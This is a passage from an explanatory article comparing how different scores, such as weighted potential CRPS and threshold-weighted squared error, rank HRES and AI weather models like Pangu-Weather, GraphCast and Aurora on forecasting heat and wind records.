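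The main objection is that recalibration also removes the model's faults. If the model in the example forecast 5 °C less every day, it would never predict more than 29 °C. Its weighted potential CRPS with a threshold of 32 °C would still be 0.125 °C, but a user who relied on the raw forecasts would never see a warning. Biegert and colleagues accept this, and describe the score as a measure of the information in a forecast that a forecaster who knows the model's systematic errors could use.

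At record levels, even that use is doubtful, because the method fits its probabilities to the same outcomes it then scores. If a place has one record in the test period, and the model's forecast for that day is its r-th highest relative to the monthly record, the scores above the record add up to (r − 1)/r times the margin by which the record was broken. The total is therefore zero if the model ranked that day first, however far below the record its forecast was.

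When Biegert and colleagues fitted the method to 2018–2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES largely held at the 99th percentile. The test could not distinguish the models on records, because the fitted distributions contain only values that have already occurred. They gave every new record zero probability, so both models got exactly the same score.

### The same forecasts under three scores

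In their October study of evaluation protocols, Biegert and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the score. They compared forecasts for 2022 from HRES and operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora. All four models started from the same analyses, which also served as the truth. HRES did best on squared error for observed records, as reported earlier. On the weighted potential CRPS, it did best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. On a threshold-weighted squared error, which counts false alarms, HRES was clearly the worst at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best.

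The reason lies in how often each model predicts a record. The table covers heat records at all lead times.

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false | Records forecast per record observed | Share of weighted squared error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |

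The weighted squared error isn't neutral either. If the record is 34 °C, forecasting 33 °C when the outcome is 35 °C gives a penalty of 1, while forecasting 35 °C when the outcome is 33 °C gives a penalty of 3. The score rewards forecasting the mean, so it suits models trained on squared error.

Biegert and colleagues split this score into miscalibration and discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separate extreme days from others. Discrimination was similar for all four models, though lowest for Pangu-Weather, and most of the differences in score came from miscalibration. But to be calibrated in this sense, forecasts of 36 °C must be followed by outcomes that average 36 °C, and a single run of a perfect model would fail that test. In the simulation above, outcomes average only 0.69 after a random draw of 2.06. The result therefore shows that users shouldn't read HRES as a mean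 forecast, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model's physics is wrong.

Selecting cases by the forecasts can also reverse a ranking. On observed wind records in 2020, HRES had a smaller error than FuXi when measured against ERA5 (1.35 versus 1.50 metres per second). When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead selected the cases where both models forecast a record, FuXi had the smaller error (0.76 versus 0.94). This selection doesn't use the outcome, but it disadvantages HRES, because a single run that forecasts a record often does so partly by chance.

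The definition of a record affects comparisons between studies more than the ranking within a study. Wessel and colleagues, who matched records by hour on a fine grid, found more heat records over land in the HRES analysis than in ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who used one maximum per month on a coarse grid, found fewer in the HRES analysis (3,514) than in ERA5 (5,129). Both studies took their thresholds from ERA5, so a model whose climate is slightly warmer than ERA5's will appear to predict too many records even if its forecasts are sound. Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that part of the AI ensembles' growing lead for extreme heat may come from this mismatch.
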